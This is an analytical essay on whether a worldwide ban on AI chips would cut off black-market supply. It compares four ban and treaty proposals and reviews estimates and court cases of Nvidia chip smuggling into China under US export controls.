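# Would a worldwide ban on AI chips cut off supply to black markets?

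## The claim, the objection and the bans they could refer to

AI chips are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models. The best-known is the H100, from the American firm Nvidia. The term does not cover the processors in phones, laptops and gaming computers, though some of these can do AI work on a small scale. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

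A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips. For an AI chip, a fab makes the processor, one of a very few specialised firms makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to it, and another plant packages the two together. The flow is the number of chips this chain produces in a year, and the stock is the number that exist on a given day. The flow can stop as soon as the factories do, but the stock shrinks only when chips wear out or somebody destroys them. Attrition is the yearly share of chips that stop working for good.

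The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries. This is a unilateral export control, in which one country, alone or with some allies, forbids sales to certain destinations while fabs keep producing chips and the rest of the world keeps buying them. Forbidden buyers still obtain AI chips, or rent time on them, through a black market. Every chip that reaches this market has at some point left its lawful owner, route or site, which is called diversion. Diversion often happens in a third country, where firms may buy chips lawfully and can then pass them on to a forbidden destination.

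People who doubt that governments could enforce a worldwide halt to AI development cite this smuggling as evidence. Supporters of a halt reply that smugglers get around export controls because the controls are partial, and that a ban without exceptions would leave them no chips to smuggle.

### The two arguments

The supporters' reply concerns a universal ban, meaning a rule in force in all or nearly all countries that stops production of new AI chips and leaves no private lawful buyer. Laid out in steps, it runs:

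1. Smugglers cannot make AI chips, so they depend on fabs for new ones.
2. They get new chips by diverting them from people or firms that may lawfully buy them.
3. A universal ban ends production and leaves no private lawful buyer.
4. A universal ban therefore starves the black market.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises, which establish only that smugglers would receive no new chips by the routes they use now. A black market could keep running and trading the chips it already held, and would lose them only through attrition, which might be slow. Today an AI chip has a working life of a few years partly because better chips keep appearing, and a ban on production would stop that.

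The objection starts from the chips that would already exist when such a ban took effect. The enforcing authority would register most of them in an inventory, but any it never found would stay unregistered, and their holders could sell them. Registered chips would be open to insider diversion, in which some of the people who run, repair, transport and inspect them steal chips or sell access to them. States have means that private smugglers lack. A holdout state, one that does not join the ban, could shelter chips openly, and a member state could hide some while claiming to comply. If even one of these sources is large, the black market would continue after the last fab shut down.

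Both arguments can be sound, because the claim is mainly about the supply of new chips and the objection is mainly about chips that already exist. Supply to unlawful buyers would then fall sharply but continue for years, and the dispute would be over how many chips and how many years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They object to plans that would monitor only newly made chips on the assumption that these will soon far outnumber existing ones. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world total.

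A reader's comment on a MIRI post about covert AI projects made the objection more concrete by naming Latin American drug cartels as the buyers. Cartels have money and an interest in unusual technology. The reader thought a halt would leave them many graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100) to buy, because the owners could no longer legally use them for profit.

### Prohibition as a tax

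The objection also has a general economic form. A ban on a good in high demand acts much like a heavy tax. It adds the smuggler's costs and risks to the price, some buyers drop out, and the trade continues as long as the remaining buyers pay enough to make it worthwhile. AI chips are productive capital, and capital tends to move to wherever it earns the most. A government can hold it back for a time, but must renew the effort every year. Sanctions on Russian oil followed this pattern. They lowered the price Russia received and changed the routes, but the oil kept flowing.

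Chips fit the pattern less well than oil does. Oil is the same whoever sells it, but the buyer of an AI chip cannot fully establish after the purchase whether somebody has built in a back door, so a chip from an unknown seller is worth less to a careful customer. The chip supply chain is also far more concentrated, with a single firm or a handful at several steps. Even if a control works only like a tax, the tax can be high enough to matter a great deal. Export controls can keep a country's stock of AI chips well below what it would otherwise be, even while some smuggling goes on, so continued smuggling does not by itself prove that a control has failed.

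A more basic limit is that the tax argument assumes an open system, in which a good is lawful and plentiful in one place and scarce in another, so traders can profit from the price difference. Unilateral export controls create this arrangement, but a universal ban would remove the place where chips are lawful and plentiful. A high black-market price could then increase supply only by drawing existing chips away from their holders or by inducing someone to make new ones in secret. Secret production is enough to supply the cocaine market, even though nearly every country forbids the drug, because growers respond to high prices by planting new crops. Advanced AI chips, however, need fabs, and fabs need lithography machines that only one company makes. The tax argument therefore carries real weight for existing chips, but for new chips only if secret production is possible.

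### Four proposals

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "ban", which people use for very different proposals. Four recent proposals differ on whether fabs may keep making AI chips, who may own the chips, and what happens to existing ones.

MIRI's proposed agreement of November 2025 is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would begin with the United States and China and add as many other countries as possible. Its central limits apply to training, the process that adjusts a model's internal parameters. Scher and colleagues state these limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of training. Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to be reported in advance, approved by American and Chinese inspectors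 on site, and monitored. Smaller runs would need no report, approval or monitoring. For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, further training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, about three times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

To help enforce its limits on training, the agreement requires member states to register every "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100e. Chips form a cluster if they share a site, work on a task together, or communicate between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would have to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared facility and hand over a register with the location, type,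 quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the agreement's technical body. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body had certified their destruction, which would prevent owners from writing off chips as scrap and then selling them.

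The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed, perform roughly 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At that rate they reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. The owner of an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore cross the lower threshold quickly, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all private individuals can afford. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

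Fabs would still make AI chips wherever inspectors could track them from fabrication to installation, and would stop only where inspectors could not. Chip sales within and between member states would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would have a presumption of denial. Private owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely. The two governments that run the agreement could cap yearly production at a level that still left room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

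A stricter option appears in the notes to an earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In September 2025 the draft was on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers warning about superintelligence. Its rules on production and sales are close to those of the November agreement, but it includes no power to cap output. Under the notes to Article VI, on chip production, governments could ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. According to the notes, this would carry less risk of diversion but would forgo everything useful the new chips could have done. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that they had shut down or were making only other kinds of chip. The November agreement repeats this fallback.

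Sceptics offer smuggling as proof that a ban would fail, but the drafters treat it as the reason for moving from monitored production to none. They say a ban would lower the risk of diversion, which is less than the strong claim that it would end diversion.

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (April 2026), by the AI safety researcher David Krueger, goes further. It proposes eliminating both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies involved and buy back chips missing from their records, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also monitor people with the relevant expertise to stop anyone from secretly rebuilding the industry. Krueger argues that consumers would lose little apart from AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much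 lately. Scher and colleagues considered a similar course. They think that if governments decommissioned existing chips along with the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build what it lacked, which would give others time to intervene. They still preferred to let chips exist so that the safe uses of current AI could continue.

The fourth proposal is a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is not a ban on chips, but it comes up in the same debates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, as both a scenario and a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, write that the deal would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

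The chip rules resemble the American rules for addictive medicines, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, the companies that buy the chips and the data centres that house them would all have to register and submit to inspection. Buyers would need further permission to resell. Authorities would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, and move them to licensed sites open to auditors from the other side. Phones and laptops would stay unlicensed, on the grounds that training one leading model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and laptops in the world.

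Meanwhile, computing power keeps growing under a common ceiling. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of computing power. He thought the restrictions alone might gain 15 to 30 years. One of the plan's authors said that Plan S, an alternative in the scenario with a much longer halt, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

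| Proposal | May fabs make new AI chips? | Who may own AI chips? | What happens to existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement, November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, under monitoring and perhaps a yearly cap | Private and public owners in member states | Owners declare clusters above 16 H100e and use them under inspection |
| Fallback in the September 2025 draft treaty (If Anyone Builds It) | No | The notes set no new rule, so existing owners would presumably remain | The draft's rules on declaration and monitoring would presumably still apply |
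| Dismantling the supply chain, April 2026 (Krueger) | No; the advanced fabs close | In the end, nobody | Governments buy them up and get rid of them |
| Plan A, July 2026 (AI Futures Project) | Yes, in registered factories, and the total grows | Registered buyers, who need permission to resell | Authorities trace them and move them to licensed data centres |

### Which proposals the claim fits

The strong claim, that smuggling would end because there would be no new chips to smuggle, fits only the fallback ban and Krueger's dismantling. Under MIRI's agreement and Plan A, fabs keep producing chips and private firms keep buying them. A supporter of either might still argue that close tracking would make diversion rare, but that depends on how good the tracking is, and the record of smuggling under export controls is fair evidence against it.

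It fits the fallback ban less well. If no new chips are made, lawful buyers can't divert them to the black market. But the notes don't mention the trade in used chips. If the rest of the draft treaty stayed in force, data-centre companies would keep their chips and sales between member states would keep their presumption of approval, so a second-hand market with lawful private buyers could survive the end of production. To turn the fallback into a fully universal ban, governments would have to prohibit private resale, for instance by allowing owners to give up chips only to the authority. Krueger's plan closes this gap by removing the chips themselves, though he concedes that the effort is "bound to miss something" and becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

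Both also depend on which countries join. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join, and MIRI's researchers expect much the same, with sanctions on reluctant countries. Until nearly all countries have joined, a ban on production works like a very broad export control, and any country that stays out and has its own fab remains a source of new chips.

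MIRI's researchers reject the premise about lawful buyers for their agreement. Aaron Scher, the agreement's first author, answered the comment about drug cartels below the MIRI post. He expected "a strong legal market for GPUs, albeit not as strong as today's", rather than a mass of useless chips, because owners could keep their chips under monitoring and run today's models on them.

This has some force as a reply about cartels, because an owner whose chips earn money lawfully has less reason to sell them to criminals. But a legal market also includes brokers, carriers and repair firms with honest business in AI chips, and a smuggler can pose as a customer of any of them. Anyone defending MIRI's agreement against the smuggling objection therefore has to argue that every sizeable lawful buyer would be noticed, rather than that no lawful buyers would remain. The register, the 14 days' warning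 and the approval of each transfer all serve to make such buyers noticeable.

Monitoring is much weaker for clusters of 16 H100e or fewer. Scher and colleagues ask member states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips and to spot people who assemble them into larger clusters. They considered registering every such chip but decided against it because they expect few to remain outside once governments have catalogued the large clusters. Two servers with eight H100s each total exactly 16 H100e and could lawfully be kept in one room undeclared, but adding a third would bring all three under the rule. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 H100e from owners of this size would have to buy out at least 625 of them, even if each held the permitted maximum, without any of them reporting it.

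Dismantling changes owners' incentives in the opposite direction. An owner with no lawful use for a chip can surrender it, hide it or sell it illegally, which makes the cartel scenario more plausible. The price the government pays then matters a good deal. Krueger's buyback, with its large mark-up, would set a minimum price on the black market, because a smuggler would have to offer more than the state does, plus enough to make up for the risk of prosecution.

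## How chips reach black markets under export controls

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the controls a year later, and in April 2025 it began to require a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. Most of what outsiders know about chip smuggling concerns violations of these controls, and it comes from criminal cases and from reporters who found smuggled chips on sale in China.

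### From the vendor to the end user

A smuggled chip usually starts in an ordinary sale. Nvidia supplies it to a server maker, which builds it into a server and sells that to a data-centre company or a distributor. The buyer is often a firm in a third country, commonly in Southeast Asia, that claims it will use the servers itself. A broker with customers in China then arranges for the servers to go there, and a reseller or the customer's own agent takes delivery. The earlier sellers may believe they have sold to a lawful user until the third-country firm passes the servers on.

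*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two main versions of this route. In one, smugglers use shell companies, which have no real business of their own, to buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, they set up a working cloud company, which rents out computing time, and buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers. The company keeps some of the chips and re-exports the rest. Sellers have more trouble spotting this kind of buyer because a cloud company has an obvious need for chips.

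Shell companies can also buy inside the United States. Hao Global, a Texas firm, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s bought from a supplier in North Carolina. According to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), the firm had almost no assets, and companies and individuals with ties to China wired it more than $50 million. The $160 million in the headline covers everything the firm bought or tried to buy. Prosecutors think about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

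People take the risk because they can resell the chips at a mark-up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists examples in *Diversion and resale* (2026). In one transaction, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million. In another, $180 million worth sold for $230 million.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch's study is the most detailed attempt to measure chip smuggling into China. It estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from the chips that go missing abroad and from the chips on sale in China. The two numbers should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then be sold in China.

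Epoch bases its estimate of diverted chips on indictments and press reports about 2024 and 2025. Leaving out attempts known to have failed, it arrives at about 157,000 chips, the equivalent of 282,000 H100s. It then lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that reports are about 80% accurate on average, and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. For the two largest cases it uses separate, wide ranges, assuming that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case, reached China.

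The correction for unnoticed smuggling matters most. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters have detected about 25% of chip smuggling. In the main text, Epoch gives a 90% probability that the true share is between 10 and 80%, though a note puts the range at 10 to 60%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch bases its figure on rates for other offences, chiefly tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because a smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals.

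The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, as a simplified calculation using the middle of each range shows. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others come to about 191,000 H100e. At 80% accuracy, 153,000 remain. If the detection rate is 25%, the true total is about 610,000. At 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% only 190,000. Epoch's own simulation, which draws from the full ranges thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

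The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops that claimed to have export-controlled chips. Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters counted sellers less often. It assumes each seller moves between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and allows for larger dealers in the months after the H20 restriction. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in those months, and that a single dealer sold about $400 million worth.

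Some buyers arrange their own imports without these sellers, so Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the market and scales up its result to cover the rest. The median resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the size of their business, and both are uncertain.

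Epoch averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The estimate includes only chips that physically entered China, not computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

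Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's, but their ranges overlap with its range. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates as Epoch compiled them, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, total |
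|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), including 2024 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch assumes that recent, faster models made up a larger share of the smuggled chips. The estimates' broad agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk and Epoch both drew on CNAS. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and the resale half of Epoch's study takes its ranges for sellers and volumes largely from CNAS. Only Epoch's count of diversion cases is mostly new.

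CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. In late 2023, CNAS had judged that smuggling was still fairly small but that larger operations would follow. Even the low end of Epoch's interval supports that prediction.

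### The two cases that dominate the count

Two companies account for most of the alleged diversion. Epoch attributes about 141,000 H100e to the Supermicro case and 111,000 to Megaspeed, together roughly 89% of the 282,000 H100e in its table. In both cases the hardware was new, and a company outside China obtained it through normal commercial channels. Neither scheme could have worked as alleged if fabs had not made the chips.

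In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the two Supermicro men used an unnamed company in Southeast Asia as a front to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, allegedly went through Taiwan to Southeast Asia and then to China. Prosecutors also say the defendants gave Supermicro's compliance staff false papers and deceived company auditors and government inspectors about where the servers were. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the front company accounted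 for about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in those years.

The indictment gives a dollar figure for servers sent to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there. It also alleges that most of the front company's purchases ended up in China, so Epoch assumes that at least half did.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish how many servers reached China. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His trial began on 2 November, according to *Super Micro Aktie*, an article on a German investment site, and nobody appears to have reported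 a verdict by early December. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

In a related case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal exports of AI servers to China. They reportedly include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which relays a report from Ars Technica.

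The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia accounted for about 86,000 in an inventory of Megaspeed's sites. Epoch's figure of 50,000 possibly diverted chips is the difference between these two numbers. This gap does not show where the chips went, and Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

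American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry but has disclosed no charges, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary re-exported its chips. After months it had not established that any were shipped, and the prime minister said there was no evidence that hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its processors.

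On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked firms on its Entity List, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to sell them American goods and will probably not get one. A listing reflects official suspicion and is not a court finding. One of the six firms belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies diverting chips and plans to challenge the decision, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

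The 89% figure therefore depends on how many of the allegations are true. Even if Epoch's total for Megaspeed should be zero, the Supermicro case makes up 82% of what remains. The strictest reading counts nothing for Megaspeed and only the $510 million for Supermicro, which leaves about 29,000 H100e from the two cases, or roughly half of the reduced total.

The other cases look similar, so they also support the argument about new hardware. Epoch lists only about 470 of the remaining chips as A100s, the generation before the H100. Singapore's case against Aperia, in which Epoch counts around 10,000 chips, also began with bulk purchases. Prosecutors there say two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. By November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies.

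### What the rules looked like in December 2026

The controls have changed since the period Epoch studied, partly in response to these cases. The most direct change is a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain buyers connected to the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the United Arab Emirates falls under a similar requirement. A local cloud company in Singapore can no longer simply order the newest Nvidia servers, as Megaspeed once did.

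The same rule restricts rented computing. Before it, Chinese companies could use chips they had no right to import by renting them in foreign data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, had advised that the controls did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing, which TechCrunch calculated to be roughly that of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement can also apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the owner starts using them to serve such customers, according to The National Law Review's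 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Congress may soon require a way to check where exported chips are. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but it was not yet law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Either software that reports a chip's location or periodic inspections would qualify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill does not require surprise visits, so a dishonest owner could prepare for an inspection. Nvidia has said it will require specialised AI cloud companies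 outside the United States to run its own tracking software.

Prosecutors have also become more active. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and the bill went to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

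Because of these measures, smuggling up to 2025 is a poor guide even to future smuggling under export controls. The measures might reduce smuggling well below Epoch's estimate for 2025, or smugglers might move to countries that the new licence rule does not cover. Either way, AI chips would still be made and sold legally.

### Which channels would survive a ban

Smuggling channels depend to different degrees on fabs producing chips, on someone being allowed to buy them legally, and on sellers at the destination being able to trade them openly. A universal ban would by definition end production and legal purchases, and it would end open trade wherever governments enforced it.

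Purchases through third-country cloud companies depend most heavily on continued chip production and lawful buyers. The front company places large orders for recent chip models, and its supplier fills them because the company appears to be a lawful customer. Under a ban that left no new chips and no private customers, no supplier could fill a large order, and the order itself would be evidence of a crime. Lawful resale in China matters less to this route, since the brokers in the Supermicro case already had customers there.

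Shell companies fail for the same reasons, except that a shell could try to buy old chips from their owners. If a ban still allowed private resale, as the fallback in MIRI's draft treaty might, the shell could pose as a second-hand dealer.

Small traders depend on suppliers further up the chain, so a ban would cut off their new stock too. They also rely more than anyone else on being able to sell openly in the destination country. According to Epoch, Chinese law does not forbid reselling chips that are under US export controls, so traders can advertise online, show photographs of their stock and give interviews to foreign newspapers. If China joined the ban and enforced it, traders would have to find customers without advertising, and both would risk prosecution. People who already knew each other could still make small deals with whatever chips they had.

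Second-hand sales could continue after chip production stopped. A ban could make more owners willing to sell, because unlawful buyers would offer higher prices once no new chips were being made. Smugglers have little interest in old chips while factories produce faster models every year and they can get new ones. That would change under a ban, so the second-hand share of the black market could become large even if it is very small today. Epoch's table does not show the current share because it does not separate new from used hardware.

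Black-market customers could also keep renting computing power after the chip factories close, since the chips stay where they are and only the results of the computation cross the border. Renting requires an operator who has working chips and is willing to serve the customer. Under a ban that left data centres in private hands, operators could sell time to black-market customers until their machines failed. If only the authority held chips, illicit renting would require help from its staff or a site it had not found.

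| Channel | Needs new production? | Needs lawful buyers? | Needs lawful resale at the destination? | Under a universal ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-country cloud companies | Yes | Yes | No, if customers are already lined up | Ends |
| Shell companies | Yes, for new chips | Yes, as cover | No, though it helps | Ends for new chips; could turn to used ones |
| Small traders | Mostly | Yes, somewhere up the chain | Largely | Shrinks to hidden sales of existing chips |
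| Second-hand sales | No | No, though lawful trade gives cover | No, though it helps | Continues and could grow |
| Rented computing abroad | Not in the short run | It needs an operator with chips | No, because no chip changes hands | Continues only at sites outside the authority's control |

### How much of the flow a ban would remove

If the allegations are true, a ban would have cut off at least 89% of the supply in the alleged cases, the share Epoch attributes to Supermicro and Megaspeed. It would probably have cut off nearly all of that supply, because the remaining cases involve few older chips.

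The 89% figure might overstate the share of new hardware in the whole trade, because unreported deals could involve more used chips. Large schemes attract investigators and leave orders, payments and customs records, whereas acquaintances trading a few used chips leave much less evidence.

The models on sale are partial evidence that many smuggled chips were new rather than second-hand. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the Supermicro defendants allegedly began shipping in large numbers once it became available. The totals in Epoch's table imply that each of these chips equals about 2.5 H100e, so half of 280,000 chips would be about 350,000 H100e, a little over half of everything smuggled through 2025. Chips that had only recently gone on sale can hardly have come from a large second-hand trade. Epoch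 bases its assumption partly on the Supermicro case, so this evidence is not fully independent of that case, but the *Financial Times* also found the B200 widely available on the Chinese market.

The share of used chips is higher under an assumption deliberately unfavourable to a ban. If the alleged 282,000 H100e are taken at face value and the total is Epoch's median of 660,000, then 378,000 went unreported. If half of those were used chips, as was every alleged chip outside the two big cases, used chips would make up about 219,000 H100e, or a third of the total. A ban would still have stopped the other two-thirds. On the available evidence, the supporters of a ban are right that it would stop most of the present flow.

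A ban would not remove the chips that smugglers had delivered to China before it began. These amount to several hundred thousand H100e, and many of them would be missing from any inventory.

### What carries over from one regime to another

Export controls also leak because some countries along the smuggling route have had no duty to enforce them. Singapore has said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as Head Topics notes in *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed only for breaches of Singaporean law. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, after much of the alleged diversion had happened. Under a worldwide ban, the supplier, transit and destination countries would all outlaw the trade, so the current volume of smuggling cannot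 show how much would get past all of them.

A worldwide ban might increase demand on the black market. Under export controls, most of the world can buy AI chips legally, and Chinese firms have had some legal alternatives. A worldwide ban would end legal sales everywhere at once, so illegal buyers might appear in countries that have none today, including the United States. Smuggling surged after the H20 was restricted in 2025, which suggests that buyers turn to the black market when they lose a legal supply.

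The difficulty of enforcement carries over more directly to a ban. If the Supermicro allegations are true, senior people at a large American company helped to deceive its compliance staff, and inspectors could not rely on what they saw when they visited a site. A ban would depend on similar inspections to confirm that registered chips were still in place. Officials spotted suspicious activity at Megaspeed in 2024 but did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. Enforcement has also been short of money. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than twice the $55 million that BIS had to spend on enforcing export controls in a year.

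MIRI's agreement and Plan A would both still allow lawful chip production and private buyers, so inspectors would also have to catch front companies. In the Supermicro case, one such company allegedly ordered real servers, rented its own warehouse and claimed to be the end user.

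## Whether production of new chips would stop

A production ban would end most of today's smuggling only if the fabs obeyed it and other governments could check that they did. Both are easier when few firms are involved, and several steps in making an AI chip each depend on at most three companies.

### The steps and who controls them

Chip production starts with design, and Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. But a design is a set of files, and a fab that already has them can keep using them even if Nvidia shuts down, so governments would gain little by stopping design work.

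The fab prints the design in layers onto silicon wafers, using lithography machines that project each pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Output of the standard model should reach about 65 in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026). ASML ships so few machines that a halt would be easy to check. But a halt would mainly prevent expansion, because the machines already in fabs would keep running as long as somebody maintained them.

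The Taiwanese company TSMC had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover all contract-made chips. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the advanced processors in AI chips at around 90%. They think only two or three plants could run the process used to make most AI chips in 2025.

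Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty led by China. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a separate agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

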